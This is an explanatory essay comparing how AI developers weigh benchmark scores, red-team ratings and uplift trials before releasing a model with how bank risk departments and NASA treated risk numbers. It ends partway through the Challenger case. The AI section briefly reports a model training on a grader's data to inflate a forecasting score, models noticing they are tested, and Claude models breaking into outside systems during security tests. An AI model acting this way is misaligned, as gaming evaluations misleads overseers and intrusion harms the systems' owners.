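# How AI safety teams weigh test scores, red-team findings and expert judgement

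## What must a safety team decide, and what evidence does it have?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of them releases a new model, its safety team has to judge how much harm the model could do, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or by acting against its operators' wishes. No single test can settle this, so someone has to reach a decision from automated test scores, reports from experts who tried to make the model do harm, the results of a few experiments and the opinions of people who have worked with the model. Banks faced a similar problem earlier, when they began to measure financial risk with mathematical models, and researchers went into their risk departments to see how they handled it.

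### One release, from training to decision

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient case because Anthropic described the steps it took at length in the model's April 2026 system card, the technical report that developers publish with a new model.

During training, early signs pointed to a very capable model, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use an early version widely. The company had never run such a check before. Staff got access on 24 February. Anthropic then ran automated tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies. It also commissioned red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. In-house specialists wrote up the findings and asked colleagues for comments.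 The file then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk.

A safety team must decide whether a model has met a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or further review. This formal finding is called a determination. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned novel chemical and biological weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview did not cross it. A lower threshold concerned known weapons and people with only basic technical training. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about that one, but it applied the safeguards anyway, so it did not have to settle the question.

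Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, even though the formal process had concluded that catastrophic risk was low. According to a footnote, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. A risk determination is therefore an input to the release decision and does not settle it.

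A developer can release one underlying model in two forms. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offered Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos to approved organisations. A developer can also hold a model back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that risk-management guidance recommends: add safeguards, reassess the risk, and halt the release or recall the model if the risk is still unacceptable.

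### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to obtain is a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of tasks. On a multiple-choice test about virology images, human experts averaged 0.221, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, scored 0.483 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. Anyone can repeat such a test and compare models on it, but it shows only that a model can answer the questions, not that it can help a person grow a virus. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues more generally that safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for calling a model safe to deploy.

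Scores can also be misleadingly high or low. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained on it, so Anthropic threw out the affected runs. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a flaw that has already distorted some evaluations.

A low score may reflect weak elicitation, meaning that testers did not use enough effort, tools or computing power to bring out the model's full ability. When Opus 4.6 was asked to make a piece of code run faster, it achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software around it and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version of that software. Only the second result exceeds the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work.

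This matters most for a rule-out, which means showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a model must be able to do a certain task before it can dramatically speed up AI research. If it fails the task after a proper attempt to elicit its best performance, it lacks the larger ability, but success leaves the question open. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks in this way, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the best human performance on them, so they were no longer evidence of safety.

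A related problem is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that it can no longer distinguish them. For this reason, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on research tasks that have a maximum score. Tasks without a maximum still separated Mythos Preview from its predecessors, so a test can stop being useful for ruling out a capability and still rank models.

Red-team findings come from people who can follow up a suspicious answer. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists in biology and related fields tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of ability with known weapons. For novel weapons, it required a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was 2, which met the threshold for known weapons.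 Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4, so the ratings did not meet the threshold for novel weapons.

Red-teaming provides the strongest evidence when it finds something, since a single workable attack proves that the danger exists. The weight of a clean result depends on who looked for attacks and for how long. Several evaluators found the model most helpful in the fields they knew least, but one of Anthropic's experts cautioned that they may have missed its mistakes there.

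An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training, but no weapons background, to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 errors.

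Of all the evidence here, this trial comes closest to measuring what matters most, the difference the model makes to a person. But it was small, with twelve people using Mythos Preview and six using the internet alone. Such trials also take so long that the twelve had to use an earlier snapshot of the model. People using the still older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors (5.6) than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had four days to finish and the others had three. Even someone with a perfect written protocol would still have to do all the laboratory work.

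Developers also survey their own staff. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the tools around it. Such a survey draws on what people learn from weeks of daily use, which no benchmark measures. But with only 18 respondents, one person changing their answer moves the result by more than five percentage points. When Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents for the previous model, the numbers dropped. It suspected the same would happen for Mythos Preview but did not hold those discussions.

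Experts can give opinions on questions that no test settles. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. As evidence, it had access to the model, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. An expert can weigh such different kinds of evidence together, but readers cannot retrace how the expert did so. Independence is also a concern because Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

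Real-world incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an incident reported during external testing. The incident appears in the alignment assessment, the part that examines whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. An incident proves that something can happen outside a controlled test, but it gives little idea of how often, and it usually involves a model that people are already using.

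No accepted method exists for combining these kinds of evidence, and for now a person does it. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one account of risk.

### Why competent teams can read the same score differently

On one of its long virology tasks, Anthropic counted any score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Two safety teams could read these scores correctly and still disagree about what the measurement is for. One might say that only the new model crossed the threshold, and stick to that because it set the threshold in advance to prevent anyone from explaining away an unwelcome result. The other might answer that a gap of 0.02 is too small to mean anything, that both models are about equally good at the task, and that the uplift trial, in which nobody produced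 a complete protocol, is the better guide.

People can also disagree about what a threshold's wording means. Under Anthropic's rule on novel weapons, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team. The company conceded that, read literally, this covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since all of them make such a team more productive. It read the rule more narrowly and planned to revise it. A team that read the rule literally could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results. By September, the threshold was whether a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

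Sociologists of science would trace such differences to an epistemic culture, the shared habits by which a group of experts decides what counts as knowledge. The term comes from Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which compares laboratories in particle physics and molecular biology. The physicists told her that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". They treated a detector reading as a result only after combining it with theory and simulation and attaching a long list of possible errors. Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* describes how they estimated their own uncertainty from the spread among about 45 rival sets of figures for the inside of the proton. Molecular biologists, by contrast, responded to a failed experiment by varying the procedure until something worked, without stopping to find the cause, and they trusted the experience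 of whoever had done the bench work. Both fields were successful, and Knorr Cetina doubted that either could adopt part of the other's method without changing much else.

This is only an analogy for AI safety teams, but a useful one. A team with the physicists' habits would want to know the error on that 0.81 before saying anything, while one with the biologists' habits would want to spend a week using the model. In a closer precedent, Anette Mikes found that bank risk departments with similar tools gave their numbers very different weight. AI developers settle part of the matter in advance through policies that tie certain results to certain actions, but somebody still has to decide whether those results have occurred.

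### What outsiders can know

Little is known about how these arguments go inside a company. Searches of the web and of preprints in December 2026 found no published field study that observed a frontier developer's safety team deciding on a release. The nearest work relies on interviews. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 practitioners, a method chosen partly because ethnographers have difficulty getting access. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, some with current and former research scientists at frontier companies, which covered deployment decisions among other topics. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who evaluate products built on existing models, which is a different job from deciding whether to release a frontier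 model.

Ethnographers have got closer to the community around safety teams. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety movement's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, studies the researchers and engineers who make language models, according to the Foresight Institute's page on Kaplan. AI safety researchers seldom do this sort of work themselves. Of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 93.8% rely on automated metrics and about 1% study people, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026).

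The remaining evidence is documents that companies write for publication, which contain the reasons a company is willing to give. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has redactions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and warned that commitments on paper may not match practice. The policies often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated risk officer, so the orderly steps behind Mythos Preview may not be typical of the industry.

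Internal deployment means giving a new model to a company's own staff before anyone outside has it. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies make these decisions than about how they decide on public releases. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came before a decision about internal deployment.

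## How did bank risk departments come to trust or distrust numbers?

Between January 2001 and September 2005, Anette Mikes, then at the London School of Economics, studied the risk departments of two large banks, under the invented names Fraser Bank and Goethebank. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on 75 interviews with senior people at the banks in risk, lending, finance, strategy and management accounting. Goethebank also gave Mikes an office in its central risk department and let her watch staff at work and join their informal meetings. Fraser Bank let her attend an internal workshop on risk policy, then gave her wide access to study how its methods had developed.

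Between June 2006 and June 2010 Mikes did another 53 interviews at five more institutions, Banks A to E, to check whether the first two were unusual. The evidence from these five is weaker than that from the first two because it is mostly risk officers' accounts of their own work.

Fraser and Goethebank are worth comparing because they were of similar size, offered similar services and had a reputation for advanced risk management. Each had turned to modern methods after a painful loss, Fraser in the British credit crisis of the early 1990s and Goethebank in the Russian bond crisis of 1998. They also had much the same tools. But Fraser had a large investment bank integrated into the group, while Mikes studied only the part of Goethebank's group outside investment banking.

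The two risk departments differed in how far people believed the output of their models. Mikes uses the term "calculative culture" for an organisation's attitude to what numbers and models can and cannot show. Fraser had a culture of quantitative enthusiasm, in which risk officers treated measurements as close to the true risk and kept extending them to new areas. Risk officers at Goethebank took measurements as signs of a trend and relied on judgement to make decisions, an attitude Mikes calls quantitative scepticism. *Enterprise risk management in action* (Mikes, 2005), an earlier account, calls Goethebank "BWT" and the two attitudes "calculative idealism" and "calculative pragmatism".

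### Economic capital, the number they disagreed about

Both banks sorted their risks into three groups. Market risk is the risk that prices, interest rates or exchange rates move against the bank, and credit risk is the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events.

Measuring any one type of risk is first-order measurement. Analysts collect data on past losses, estimate how likely a loss of each size is, and find the loss that the bank should exceed only rarely. If the 99th-percentile loss over a year is 100, the bank expects to lose more than 100 in one year out of a hundred. Traders call this figure value-at-risk.

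Economic capital applies the same idea to every kind of risk, with one time horizon and one probability level, so that a bank can combine the results, which is second-order measurement. The total is the capital the bank should hold to survive a very bad year, and banks often define "very bad" by the credit rating they want. Firms rated AA by Standard & Poor's had historically defaulted with a probability of 0.03% a year, so a bank that wanted that rating aimed to survive the year with 99.97% confidence.

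The combining step is where most of the difficulty lies. Take two business units whose yearly losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and suppose each has a 99th-percentile loss of 100. In a normal distribution the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so each unit's standard deviation is about 43. The 99th-percentile loss of the two together depends on ρ, the correlation between their losses:

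combined figure = √(100² + 100² + 2ρ × 100 × 100)

If the units are independent, ρ is 0 and the combined figure is about 141. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 173, and if the units always move together, ρ is 1 and the figure is 200. The bank's capital need therefore differs by up to 59 across these cases, though only the correlation has changed. Analysts have to estimate the correlation from past data, but Bank C's risk officers had learned that correlations rise in a crisis, when the estimate matters most.

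Raising the probability level to 99.97% also increases what each unit needs on its own from 100 to about 148, assuming the normal distribution still holds that far out. No bank has enough history to check that assumption, because an event with an annual probability of 0.03% happens about once in 3,300 years.

Once a bank has calculated its total economic capital, it can divide that total among its units and charge them for their shares. Suppose a unit makes a profit of 15 and pays 10% a year on economic capital of 100. After the charge of 10, its "economic profit" is 5. If a new model raises the unit's capital to 140, its economic profit falls to 1, even though its customers and loans are the same. The method for dividing capital also determines which units benefit from diversification. Two identical, independent units could split the saving of 59 equally, but real units differ in size and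 in how closely their losses move with those of the rest of the bank, so there is more than one defensible way to divide the saving.

### Fraser Bank

Fraser had been developing ways to measure its risks since 1993, first market risk and then credit risk. The director of risk policy opened an interview by saying, "If you want to manage risk, you have to quantify it." Senior officers judged their department's progress by how much of the bank's risk its models covered.

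The same director drew Mikes a chart with two axes, one for how well the bank could measure a risk and one for how easily it could trade, hedge or insure it. Market and credit risk scored high on both, and the director regarded them as under control. Strategic and legal risk scored low on both, and the department largely kept away from them. Operational risk was in the middle, and a team was working on a way to measure it. By 2007 Fraser had loss distributions for operational risks, including those from tax and computer systems.

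As the measurements spread, jobs changed. Once the risk department had adopted value-at-risk, it took over most of the treasurer's work managing market risk. The chief credit officer, who had made the big lending decisions, now mainly managed the whole loan portfolio.

Fraser combined the measurements into economic capital for each unit and for the group. Even here, people took the numbers less literally than their slogans suggest. When the total exceeded the bank's actual capital, they tolerated a figure of up to 120% of it because, they reasoned, nobody could measure such things exactly. But the units' shares of the total affected planning and pay. Business units had to use the risk department's method in the plans they submitted, the planning department negotiated on that basis, and growth in economic profit was the main item in the scorecard that set people's pay.

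Because pay was at stake, people at the bank argued over how to allocate economic capital. Starting in the mid-1990s, the bank's growth left more and more of this capital at the centre, unassigned to any unit. The economic capital team thought some units were taking more risk than their past losses suggested, and it proposed a new way to divide the capital. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, called its new share unacceptable.

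The dispute lasted two years. The unit's experts attacked the method for being unlike anyone else's and accused the head of the team of a personal vendetta. He had presented the same method at industry conferences as leading-edge work and could not believe that he was losing the argument inside the bank. He and his team eventually left. The problem remained, and in 2002 the centre still held 8% of average economic capital. Planners worried that investors would ask why.

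The next head of economic capital had a doctorate in physics and had worked in the unit that had defeated the first team. He asked for a steering group that included the most powerful units as well as the directors of risk and finance. He said the units "wanted to minimise their portion of the more accurate pie." In November 2002, the group unanimously approved a method of about average sophistication for the industry. It raised everyone's capital without singling anyone out.

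Mikes concludes that even valid risk numbers don't work unless people make them work. The case supports this well, because the bank could not use a number that its own specialists believed in. It doesn't show whether the compromise was more or less accurate than the method it replaced, and nobody seems to have settled the disagreement by testing one against the other.

Very little of this reached Fraser's executive board. The board discussed economic profit, but the accounts it saw included the charge for risk in operating costs and did not separately show the capital figures behind it. The planning department and the risk officers who supplied its method gained influence, but the risk officers who wanted a voice in strategy did not. The director of risk reporting wanted to act as a "licensed jester" who could challenge decisions before the board made them, but a reorganisation sidelined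 him further and he left. Mikes puts part of the blame on the risk officers' own convictions. They wanted to measure a strategic problem before they spoke about it, and often there was no measure for it.

### Goethebank

Goethebank's risk department had about 30 people at headquarters, compared with 1,430 in credit management, and it reported to the chief financial officer. Like Fraser's risk department, it measured market and credit risk and calculated economic capital, but its staff were much more willing to point out flaws in the results.

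The market-risk team's new method for hedge fund investments halved the measured risk. Traders were delighted because they had always thought the old figure was too high. The head of the team was convinced that the new method was better but still worried about "huge risks, which are not covered at all". This doubt differed from Fraser's, where the arguments were mostly about getting a better number.

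Goethebank was also flexible about its limits. Mikes noticed on a chart that the limit for these investments rose in steps as the risk rose, and asked the chief risk officer whether the limit was simply following the risk. He answered that this was a sub-limit, that the bank had never exceeded the overall limit set by its board, and that adjusting a limit was reasonable if you understood what you were dealing with. That last point depends on whether the bank did understand these investments, which a chart cannot show.

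The two banks differed most clearly on operational risk. Goethebank's director of operational risk was a career banker from the operations side, and he saw no point in putting all his effort into a figure that would certainly be wrong when something happened. Instead, he collected reports of losses above a certain size, went through them with the business units and asked how to prevent the next one. AI developers are in a similar position with catastrophic risk, because they have plenty of test scores but no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate a distribution.

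Goethebank did combine its measurements. It reported economic capital to the board every month, and the board had to approve an overall limit for the group, but the bank did not use the number for anything else. After trouble in the insurance division, the head of the economic capital team proposed using it to monitor the units' performance. The strategy and control department already had profit-and-loss accounts and the regulator's solvency measure for that, and its head replied that anyone who read those numbers could have learned a lot "without any fancy calculations". The head of the economic capital team withdrew the proposal and left, as his counterpart at Fraser had done.

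A bank may decline to use a number because it dislikes what the number shows, and not only because it doubts the number. Goethebank had planned a programme to manage its units by the value they created for shareholders, which would have needed economic capital. The director in charge recalled that the first results looked bad and that management then decided to keep them internal.

The chief risk officer brought the measured risks to the board but did not think they were the important ones. He wanted to discuss whether the bank had the right strategy, or whether it should expand retail banking at home or abroad. He and the group's two other most senior risk officers wrote a report on the most dangerous things that could happen, such as a rise in interest rates or more defaults among American energy companies. When Mikes asked whether this was the strategy department's territory, he said it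 was not if a bank had a chief risk officer, because "that's what you pay him for".

Only the insurance division's risk committees provide figures for how much attention each kind of evidence received. They scheduled 15 to 30 minutes for quantitative analyses and 45 to 90 minutes for special issues, which line managers presented and members discussed from experience. Time is a rough guide to how much the evidence counted, since a number that everybody accepts needs little discussion. Still, the division's chief risk officer chose the special issues, and managers knew they would have to explain themselves in front of the chief executive.

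The sceptical bank's board saw its economic capital figures every month but focused on other things. The enthusiastic bank's board made decisions that depended on such figures without seeing them. At Goethebank, the senior risk officers gained influence personally. The chief credit officer told Mikes that the chief risk officer had gained weight in strategic decisions, partly through private conversations with important people. Such influence is hard for outsiders to trace.

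### Power's cycle and its exceptions

In the 2011 paper, Mikes used the cases to test a theory by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Power argued in *Counting, Control and Calculation* (2004) that performance measurement develops in a cycle of innovation, crisis and reform, and keeps expanding into new parts of social and economic life. In Mikes's summary, experts find a way to count something and use the count for control. When something goes wrong, they respond by calculating more.

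Early rules required banks to measure credit risk and hold capital against it. Regulators added market risk in 1996 and operational risk in the next reform. *The invention of operational risk* (Power, 2003) describes how operational risk grew from a leftover category, for things that were hard to quantify or insure, into a key part of global banking regulation. As it did, banks fought the regulators over definitions, data and the limits of quantification.

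After the financial crisis, Power blamed part of the failure on a poor understanding of how much risk an organisation is willing to take. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he wrote that the security firm-wide risk management provides is "at best limited to certain states of the world". But critics had little detailed evidence from inside firms, as Crawford and Nilsson (2018) later pointed out. Mikes set out to supply some.

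At Fraser, as Power predicted, a crisis over the method led to a new method, and measurement spread to operational risk. Goethebank's risk department, by contrast, came out of a period of losses with more discussion and only basic measures of operational risk. Mikes therefore argues that this cycle depends on a bank's calculative culture and that measurement does not inevitably spread.

I would state the finding slightly more narrowly under a stricter standard of proof, because Goethebank's economic capital team attempted exactly the step that Power describes.

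Another department stopped it. Regulation pushed all seven banks to build much the same models, so scepticism affected how people used the numbers far more than whether they had them.

### Boundary-work at seven banks

Mikes uses the idea of boundary-work to explain how an attitude turns into a way of working. Boundary-work is the arguments experts use to settle what belongs to their job. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term to describe how scientists do this. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed how practical science was when he compared it with religion, and how theoretical it was when he compared it with engineering.

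Gieryn distinguished three types of boundary-work. In expansion, experts claim new territory. In expulsion, they deny that their rivals are real experts. In the protection of autonomy, they keep outsiders from directing their work, and may also refuse responsibility for what others do with it. Mikes found all three in the banks, and the five later cases show how they relate to each culture.

| Bank | Main business | Calculative culture | Risk officers' part in decisions |
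|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retail and commercial banking in the UK | Enthusiasm | Monthly report to the board on trends in expected losses |
| B | Investment-banking arm of a global group | Enthusiasm | Economic capital limits for each division, with yearly board approval |
| C | Large retail bank and investment bank | Enthusiasm | Seat on the group executive board |
| D | Retail, commercial and investment banking | Scepticism | Challenges to fast-growing units at quarterly reviews |
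| E | Retail and commercial banking in emerging markets | Scepticism | Approval of each large corporate loan before the bank makes it |

Fraser's risk officers expanded their role by describing measurement as "more professional" than the treasurer's experience. The sceptics at Goethebank and Bank D also expanded their role, but into planning and strategy. Bank E is the clearest case of expulsion. Its deputy chief risk officer said that risk management was "chemistry, not particle physics", and thought other banks split risk into too many compartments.

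The same officer told Mikes about a sugar company that wanted a loan. Its finances looked good, but it depended on government subsidies, so he turned it down. The subsidies ended and the company failed. The story illustrates what judgement can add to a credit model, but it is weak evidence that judgement works. A bank seldom learns which of the loans it refused would have been repaid, and people remember their successes.

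The risk departments at Banks A and B protected their autonomy by limiting their job to measurement. Bank A's chief risk officer modelled portfolios of similar loans, such as mortgages, and left major changes in the outside world to the chief executive and the board. After losses in the financial crisis, Bank B's director of risk methodologies said that suggesting the board cut its risks had not been part of the job. A clear limit gives a risk department independence, but it can leave nobody in charge of the risks outside it. Sceptics did not set a clear boundary between measurement and other decisions. They gained influence and were readier to accept responsibility, but they were also closer to the people they were supposed to check.

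Bank C fits the "enthusiast" label less neatly. Its chief risk officer insisted on a common measure for market and credit risk but refused to quantify operational risk, which he compared to judging road safety by counting deaths. During the crisis, he had a list of the bank's nine largest positions on his desk every morning at nine. The figures had not been through the usual price checks, which took months, and he accepted that they might be wrong in order to have them sooner.

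Enthusiasts use judgement too. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes them as using it at a different stage from sceptics. Enthusiasts put as much judgement as they can into designing the model, so that little is left to argue about when the result comes out. Sceptics keep the model simple and argue about the result afterwards.

### When the models learn for themselves

Later research on trading firms adds a mixed type. For *Model Talk* (2020), Kristian Bondo Hansen interviewed data scientists, software developers, traders and portfolio managers who work with trading algorithms. Some trusted their models completely, and some doubted the models' accuracy throughout. A third group, whose culture Hansen calls "pragmatic idealist", was sceptical while building a model but trusted it once it was in use. An AI developer that argued at length over a capability threshold and then applied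 it mechanically at release would resemble this third group.

Hansen also argues that complex machine-learning models change these cultures and displace human judgement. A sceptic in Mikes's banks could still ask what a simple model had left out, which is harder when nobody can easily follow how the model works. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to investment. As the title suggests, machine learning can add uncertainty as well as absorb it.

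### What seven banks can establish

Evidence from the seven banks shows that competent risk departments with similar tools can give numbers very different weight. The evidence on Fraser and Goethebank comes from years of contact, many interviews and internal documents, and the finding would hold even if no other bank behaved like either of them. It is much less certain how common each culture is or what produces it.

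Mikes sorted the banks into two groups partly by how their risk officers used measurement, so the finding that the groups use measurement differently is partly circular. The survey in *Risk Management at Crunch Time* avoids some of this circularity. Between June 2006 and June 2007, Mikes asked chief risk officers at fifteen banks about their attitudes to models, and separately counted how many of twelve modelling projects each bank had finished. Eight officers were enthusiasts and seven were sceptics. The sceptics had finished fewer projects, as the theory predicts, but only four of the eight enthusiasts had finished many.

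The survey also weakens the idea that enthusiasts give up influence over strategy. Of the eight officers most involved in strategic decisions, four were enthusiasts and four were sceptics. But an identical remark by a risk officer appears in both studies, so the samples probably overlap and the fifteen banks are not a fully independent check. The labels also divide a continuous scale at zero, so two officers with nearly the same answers can receive opposite labels.

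Culture is also hard to separate from circumstances. The strongest enthusiasts for models worked at banks with large investment-banking businesses, where price data are plentiful and models work comparatively well. Large corporate loans are fewer and less alike, so a lender has good reason to look at each one. In *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009), Mikes links enterprise risk management "by the numbers" to pressure for shareholder value, and a "holistic" style to demands for better internal control. Seven banks are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from such pressures and how much from the convictions of the people in charge.

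A bank can have more than one culture. Goethebank's economic capital team believed in its numbers more than its colleagues did, and a separate study, *Consistent forecasting vs. anchoring of market stories*, found two cultures of modelling within a single bank. Arena et al. (2010) add that risk management can mean different things in the same organisation at different times. "Fraser believed" therefore means that the people who prevailed at Fraser believed it.

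The banks are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the cases against public records. Deutsche Bank also helped to pay for the early fieldwork. The largest gap is that none of these studies measures whether enthusiasts or sceptics made better decisions. Mikes wrote up the fifteen-bank survey during the credit crisis and thought it was too early to say which banks had come through best.

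## How has each culture failed in banks and spaceflight?

A few failures in banking and spaceflight left enough evidence to work out what the numbers showed, who doubted them and whose view won. For most of the banks, that evidence is what risk officers told Anette Mikes, while the investigators of JPMorgan's 2012 losses and the Challenger accident had internal documents and could question witnesses. These cases all drew attention because they went wrong, so they don't show how often the same habits worked.

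### Banks A and B in the credit crisis

Bank A's chief risk officer used automatic rules for as many decisions as possible. His figures came from the recent history of similar loans, so they were reliable only while the underlying chances of loss stayed the same. People at the bank understood this, but he left the chief executive and the board to consider what would happen if conditions changed.

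Bank B had gone further and combined its market and credit risks into economic capital. Its director of risk methodologies told Mikes that without comprehensive and consistent measurement, even skilled people were "not looking at the true picture". The chief risk officer helped set the agenda of a monthly committee on capital and risk, but the committee left strategy to the executive board.

Both banks lost a lot of money in the crisis. Bank B's portfolios did especially badly in extreme conditions, and diversification protected it less than its staff had expected. Afterwards the director of risk methodologies said the models had not failed and described the problem as "just failure of creativity". Nobody had described a particular disaster to the board and asked it to choose between paying to reduce the risk and knowingly accepting it. He said a bank has to spend money to avoid a disaster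 while the disaster is still uncertain.

He has a point, since a model of normal conditions isn't meant to cover abnormal ones. But if a risk department calls its framework comprehensive, the board has little reason to suspect that nobody is managing the risks it leaves out. His account is also convenient for a risk officer after large losses. Mikes thinks the boundary helped both departments deflect blame, and it may have looked sharper afterwards than before.

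It is less clear that banks should respond by trusting models less. Many banks' models were unfinished when the crisis began, although Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, refer to "the failure of sophisticated quantitative risk models" in it. Mikes found projects still in progress or under repair in the survey of fifteen banks that ended in June 2007. An enthusiast could fairly reply that the banks needed more measurement. Bank C's head of country risk made a similar point, saying that if the people responsible for market risk, credit and the treasury had worked together three years earlier, they would have seen sooner that their risks were correlated.

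### JPMorgan's London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Traders in London had built up the positions for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The positions were so large that one of the traders became known as the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

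In January 2012 the office's daily value-at-risk went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model for the office. Reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were the same. That put the office back under its limit, and the traders kept adding to the portfolio.

The bank's own inquiry later found that staff had been running the new model through spreadsheets they updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error made prices look less volatile than they were.

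Another measure, by contrast, put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The actual loss was close to that figure, though partly by luck, because the measure estimated a rare bad outcome, not the most likely one. Between January and April the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times. In May the bank dropped the new model and restated the office's value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

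JPMorgan's office accepted the halved risk figure, which let it carry on, and rejected the $6.3 billion figure, which didn't. People often say the office trusted a model too much, but that is only half right. Someone who consistently believed in measurement would have found $6.3 billion alarming, and a consistent sceptic would have distrusted a risk figure that halved overnight. Goethebank's market-risk team also once halved a measured risk by changing its method, but the head of that team went on worrying about what the figure left out.

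### Goethebank in 2002

During the European insurance crisis of 2002, Goethebank's economic capital figures showed a worsening trend in its insurance division's share portfolio. According to Mikes, managers took corrective action only after the losses also appeared in the profit-and-loss account.

Goethebank's managers treated economic capital only as a sign of trends, but when it showed a trend in 2002, they waited for the accounts. Doubts about the exact level of a figure are not a reason to ignore its direction. The accounts provided solid evidence, but only of losses that had already happened.

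If the head of the strategy and control department was right that the existing accounts already showed the trouble, managers overlooked several numbers, not just the one that was out of favour. Mikes doesn't give the size of the losses or the length of the delay, so we can't tell what earlier action would have saved. The episode also suited the economic capital team, which used it to argue for a bigger role. It is only one clear example of managers failing to use a warning they had.

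### Condition creep at Bank D

Bank D's risk officers relied on judgement and were proud of their caution. The chief risk officer admitted that the bank looked "horribly conservative" when markets were going well. A senior risk officer told Mikes that this caution wears away in a long boom, as lenders have more money and more appetite for risk, and something that was out of the question two years earlier becomes acceptable. He called this "condition creep" and gave the US property market as an example.

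Lending standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them, because each loan looks reasonable next to the last one. A risk officer who objects has to be the first to say the market has peaked. The heads of local businesses gained nothing by holding back, because their pay depended on results. A fixed numerical limit would at least have made each relaxation visible, since somebody would have had to change the number.

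This is weaker evidence than the other cases, because it is one officer's description of a tendency and Mikes reports no specific loss at Bank D that resulted from it. The bank became stricter after the crisis. Managers used to get "a big pat on the back" for fast growth in the first two months of a year, but now they had to explain it. The risk officers expected their influence to fade again once capital was no longer scarce.

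### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident examined the decision to launch as well as the physical cause.

The afternoon before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The engineers feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joint. The coldest launch until then had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol at first advised NASA not to launch below that.

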